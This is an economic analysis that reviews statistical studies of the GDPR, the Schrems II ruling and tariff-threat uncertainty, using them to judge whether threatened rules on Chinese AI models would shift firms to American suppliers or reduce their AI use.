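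## Statistical studies of rules that changed which suppliers firms use

Huawei, Kaspersky and DJI are only three cases. Economists have used records of thousands of firms to study other rules. None of these rules concerned Chinese AI models, but the studies can show whether firms change suppliers when using their current ones becomes legally riskier, and whether they later change back.

They also help distinguish switching suppliers from using less AI, which a model's usage figures can't do alone. Suppose a bank uses K3 for ten tasks, and a threat from Washington makes it stop. It moves seven of the tasks to an American model and goes back to doing the other three by hand. K3's usage would have fallen by ten tasks whatever the split. An official who wants banks to use American models would count the seven as a success and the three as a loss.

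### Websites and their outside suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data. It became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Websites rely on outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and video. These suppliers see each visitor's internet address and often identify the visitor with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Under the law, a site can be liable for what a supplier does with this data. A bank that uses a Chinese model is in a similar position, because the model may work well and still expose the bank to liability. Researchers can see which suppliers a site uses, because a visitor's browser contacts each one when it loads the page.

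Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, checked 27,303 popular sites 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018. They connected through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. The standard error, which indicates how far chance might have moved the estimate, was only 0.06 of a supplier.

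A bigger worry is that the study had no control group. Sites outside Europe couldn't serve as one because many of them also changed their behaviour, so Johnson and colleagues compared each site with itself before the deadline. This method is usually weak, but about three quarters of the fall happened within a few days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another event that would have made so many sites drop suppliers just then.

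The timing also supports the theory that firms wait for a rule if they can comply quickly. Site operators had two years' notice, and most of those who cut suppliers did so just before the deadline. DoorDash could also wait until just before a deadline to drop most of its Chinese models.

### Whether buyers moved to large suppliers

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of all the links between sites and suppliers, then adding up the squares. A market with a single supplier would score 10,000. In the week after the deadline, the score rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and it rose 25% among advertising suppliers. When a site had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

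Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of sites that used Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. The large suppliers gained market share because sites dropped the small ones faster, and few sites seem to have replaced a small supplier with a large one.

Large suppliers have more lawyers and compliance staff, which might explain why websites kept them. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handled personal data, compared with 6% among the others, so the law seems to have mattered. But in 2018 neither Google nor Facebook took part in the advertising industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent. Websites had to do extra work to use the two companies lawfully and mostly kept them anyway, so product quality was probably at least as important as help with compliance.

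Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller change. They followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 and estimated that concentration rose by 1.7%. The gap between the two studies can't be explained by how they counted Google's services, which Johnson and colleagues treated as separate suppliers and Peukert and colleagues added together. Google's combined share rose by 3.1 percentage points in Johnson and colleagues' study and by 0.3 in Peukert and colleagues' study.

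The more likely explanation is that Peukert and colleagues used data collected by computers in California, and most of their sites had neither a European owner nor a European audience. A site could drop a small advertising supplier for visitors in France but keep it for visitors in California, and their data would not show the change. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to buyers to whom a rule clearly applies, and the smaller one to the market as a whole.

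The studies also report different results on which sites reacted most, but these can both be true because the studies measured the reaction differently. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts at popular sites, but they counted suppliers, and popular sites had more of them to drop. Peukert and colleagues found deeper cuts at less popular sites, using proportional changes and counting only the world's top 1,000 sites as popular.

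### Sites outside the law

Peukert and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on spillover, because they sorted sites by whether the GDPR applied to them. These are the changes just after the law took effect:

| Owner of the site | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | European | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
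| European | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | European | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The 90% confidence interval for the last group's fall in domains runs from 2.0% to 2.4%. Sites that the law didn't bind reacted a bit more than a quarter as strongly as the sites most clearly bound by it, but there were three times as many of them. Very roughly, they dropped 23,000 links to outside domains, against 25,000 for European sites with European audiences. A weak spillover can have a large total effect when most buyers are outside the rule, as they are with Chinese models.

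Some of this may not be caution, however. A site that appeared to have no European visitors may have had a few, and the law's reach was unclear in 2018. Suppliers also changed their own behaviour. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, notes that after the GDPR, suppliers made fewer connections with one another to match their user records. If a supplier stops contacting its partners, fewer outside domains appear on every site that uses it, even if the site's operator has changed nothing.

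The spillover was also brief. By November 2018 the unbound sites contacted more outside domains than they had just before the law took effect.

Johnson and colleagues also found that, among sites with European visitors, those with a small share of them cut about twice as many suppliers as those with a large share. They suggest that the size of the fines explains this. If a site earns 5% of its revenue in Europe, a fine of 4% of its worldwide revenue would take 80% of what it earns there. That site has much less reason to risk a fine than one that earns all its revenue in Europe, which would lose only 4%.

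A rule on Chinese models would have a similar effect if a company could lose its whole business over a minor use of one, as contractors with Huawei equipment could under Section 889.

### Firms that stored less data

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud providers showing how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought. They compared 16,281 firms that used only European data centres with 16,409 that used only American ones, across many industries, from July 2015 to March 2020.

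Demirer and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, with European firms as the regulated group. They matched firms by industry and earlier cloud use, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. The study left out multinationals because they could have moved data across the Atlantic.

In the first year after the GDPR, European firms stored 12.9% less data than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms. In the second year, they stored 25.7% less, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 30%, and bought 15.4% less computing. These figures are differences in logarithms, which the paper treats as percentages, and the exact storage figure for the second year is closer to 23%. European firms did not necessarily delete any data, since their storage may have just grown more slowly.

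Most of this looks like reduced use rather than a change of provider. The results were similar for firms that bought from no other cloud provider, and for startups, which seldom own servers. Prices in Europe and America didn't diverge. A firm had little to gain by changing provider, because the GDPR covered personal data wherever the firm stored it.

The fall in computing is more surprising, because the GDPR contains little about computing. Demirer and colleagues explain it by showing that firms need data and computing together, so a firm with less data has less to process. AI rules could have similar side effects. If a new duty made every language model harder to use, companies would probably also buy less of the software and consulting that go with these models.

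The GDPR sets a vague standard. It requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and leaves firms to work out what is appropriate. Demirer and colleagues estimate that firms behaved as if the law had raised the cost of data by 22%, with increases of about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. These figures depend on a model of how firms combine data and computing, so they are less certain than the fall in storage. But they suggest that a rule covering everybody affects small firms most. Ball expected startups to be the least affected, which makes sense only if the rule or the threat does not apply to them.

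Ball's idea also depends on firms becoming more cautious when officials create more risk. Demirer and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing European countries whose data regulators had a reputation for strictness with those whose regulators did not. In the second year, storage fell by 6.3 points more in the strict countries, but the standard error was 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The measure of strictness also came from a 2008 survey, so this is a weak test.

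### Why one effect faded and the other grew

| Study | Comparison | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | The same sites before the deadline | 15% fewer suppliers after one week | None after six months, except 6% fewer in advertising |
| Peukert and colleagues | The same sites' earlier trend | 7.6% fewer outside domains at European sites with European audiences | Earlier growth resumed, but with fewer cookies |
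| Demirer and colleagues | Similar American firms | 12.9% less storage in the first year | 25.7% less in the second year |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. Websites had been adding suppliers at about 6% a year. Without the GDPR, the average site would probably have had about 15.0 suppliers by December 2018, compared with Johnson and colleagues' estimate of 14.6. So some of the effect may have lasted even though the total was back to its old level. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by using growth in America to show roughly what growth in Europe would have been without the GDPR.

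Sites could also reverse their decisions easily, because restoring a supplier takes only a few lines of code. They have a strong reason to do so, since studies that Johnson and colleagues cite found that advertising prices fall by half without cookies. By contrast, a manufacturer that has redesigned its customer records to hold less data is unlikely to change them back a few months later.

Weak enforcement probably helped the rebound. Regulators criticised the web industry repeatedly, but the French authority did not issue the first GDPR fines to sites over cookies until December 2020. Advertising suppliers, which regulators had criticised most, were the ones that stayed below their earlier level. According to HEC Paris, a French business school, a study of 29,735 sites found that the number of trackers fell after Google was fined €50m in 2019, then rose again. Weak enforcement can't be the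 whole explanation, because the firms that kept reducing their storage had the same regulators.

Other studies of tracking have produced mixed results. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found that European news sites reduced tracking at first but reversed the reduction within months. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in apps on the British Google Play store, where 15% of apps contained more than ten trackers both before and after the GDPR. Yet *Global Web, Local Privacy?* cites work showing that persistent tracking has declined in the EU. The results differ partly because researchers counted different things, such as companies, domains or cookies. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, adds that firms varied in how far they complied and that the GDPR itself affected what researchers could observe.

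A company that rents a Chinese model from a host is more like the website than the manufacturer, because it can usually switch models and switch back with little work. If a threat drove such companies away from Chinese models but no penalty followed, many might return within months. A bank that had spent a year getting an American model approved would be slower to return.

### Doubt about American clouds

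The GDPR applied to suppliers from every country. A court ruling in July 2020, known as Schrems II, created legal doubt about suppliers from one country, which is closer to the situation of Chinese models. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that had let companies send personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

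Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but they had to assess for each transfer whether foreign law would undermine the contract. ITIF (2021), an American think tank critical of the ruling, complained a year later that officials had given firms little clarity about what to do, and that a growing number of European authorities were advising people not to use cloud software in the United States. According to *Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services* (Hildén, 2021), the European Data Protection Board had recommended against processing European data unencrypted in countries whose authorities demand access to it. This condition is hard for many cloud services to meet because they need to read the data to work on it. The uncertainty lasted three years, until the European Commission approved a new agreement in July 2023 (*Empirically Measuring Data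 Localization in the EU*, 2025).

Most firms planned to keep sending data abroad after the ruling. Computer Weekly's *Over half of firms intend to continue US data transfers* reports a survey by the law firm Fieldfisher, which received 138 anonymous responses after the decision. Only 12% of the firms said they would rely less on data processors in America and other countries outside the European Economic Area, 57% said they would not, and most of the rest were undecided. Some 5% intended to stop sending data abroad. If an assessment found a transfer risky, 4% would forbid it and 57% would try to make it lawful with extra safeguards, such as encryption, new contract terms or local hosting.

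These were only intentions, but the market figures are consistent with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 69% of the European cloud market in the second quarter of 2021, and their share was rising, according to Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that the three held 70% four years later. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stopped falling.

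If customers had moved 5% of their spending with the three American companies to European ones, the European share would have risen by about three and a half points, but no such rise appears. Smaller effects are harder to rule out because there is no comparison group. The ruling may have helped end the European providers' decline in 2022, or those providers may have been left with the customers who most wanted a local company. The totals also include work that involves no personal data, which the ruling didn't affect.

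European firms stayed with the American clouds partly because they had few good substitutes. Regulators also can't easily punish nearly every firm, and about 75% of those in the Fieldfisher survey said that at least half of their data processors were outside the European Economic Area. The American providers could also keep European data in European data centres, which let customers reduce their legal risk without switching providers. American companies have done much the same with Chinese models by running them on American hosts.

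The privacy group noyb complained about 101 websites that sent data to America through Google Analytics or a Facebook service, and regulators eventually acted. According to the law firm VISCHER, the Austrian authority ruled against the use of Google Analytics in December 2021, and the French one did so in February 2022. Clickport's *Schrems III* (2026) reports that France gave sites a month to comply, and that this wave of enforcement paused when the new agreement took effect. In August 2026 that agreement was facing an appeal, after courts had struck down two earlier ones. Market figures up to 2025 suggest that few firms acted on the view that American clouds will never be legally safe in Europe, though a cautious firm might have reached that conclusion by now.

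A stricter rule could remove local hosting as a workaround. EUISS (2025), the EU's security think tank, describes a proposed clause in a European certification scheme for cloud services. To reach the highest level, a provider would need European headquarters, a European majority owner and European data centres. The DeepSeek order similarly goes beyond data location.

### When the threat is the only change

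The GDPR and Schrems II changed the law, but Ball's claim also covers threats that never become law. Economists have two well-known ways of studying such threats.

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting how many articles in ten large American newspapers mentioned the economy, uncertainty, and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". When the index rose, firms in industries that sell a lot to the federal government cut investment more than other firms did. In the economy as a whole, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 tended to precede a fall of about 6% in investment.

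The first result supports Ball's view that firms with government customers are the most sensitive to policy. The second result may overstate the effect of uncertainty itself, because newspapers also write about uncertainty when the economy is already in trouble. The study measures whether firms invest, not whose products they buy, so it is evidence that general uncertainty reduces activity but provides little evidence about whether a threat to one supplier helps another.

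*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) is more useful on that point. Throughout the 1990s, Chinese goods faced the same low American tariffs as goods from most countries, but this treatment needed renewal every year, and members of Congress repeatedly tried to revoke it. Revocation would have raised the average tariff in 2000 from about 4% to about 31%. Congress never revoked it, and the threat largely disappeared when China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

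Handley and Limão compared products that had faced threatened tariff increases of different sizes. Chinese exports grew most after 2001 in the products that had faced the largest threatened increases, as would be expected if the threat had held back trade. Handley and Limão attribute more than a third of the growth in China's exports to America between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the threat. Pierce and Schott studied the same change and found that American manufacturing jobs fell most in the industries where the threat had been greatest. The threat had apparently redirected business by keeping some of it with American producers.

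This is the strongest statistical support for Ball's claim, since a measure that Congress never took seems to have held back purchases from Chinese suppliers for years. It is also evidence against the idea that empty threats quickly lose their effect. But the threat was specific. Anyone could look up the tariff a product would face, and the date of the next decision was known. An importer could therefore work out what it stood to lose, which a bank wondering about "regulatory risk" can't do.

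The effect was also strongest in industries where firms had to spend a lot to start exporting, as the theory of waiting would predict. Trying a new model at a host costs very little, so the effect on a company that does nothing more should be much weaker than it was on Chinese factories. The effect on a bank that must spend months on testing and approval may be closer to what the factories experienced.

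Buyers can also respond by changing when they buy. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian) found that American importers stocked up on Chinese goods before the yearly decision on whether to renew China's low tariffs, and bought less afterwards. A company that fears a ban on K3 can similarly download the weights beforehand, and unlike imported goods, the weights don't get used up.

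In an experiment on AI rules, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed American managers about their plans after showing some of them, chosen at random, information about possible AI regulation. Those who read it said they were less likely to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, and less on training staff and on buying AI products from outside suppliers. Because the groups were chosen at random, the comparison is cleaner than in any of the GDPR studies, but the managers were only describing what they might do, three years before ChatGPT.

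The managers read about regulation of AI in general, which they could not have avoided by switching suppliers. A threat to regulate only Chinese models would leave American ones available, so it should cause more switching and fewer abandoned projects than the managers' answers suggest. The exception is companies that need open weights and can't find a good enough American model.
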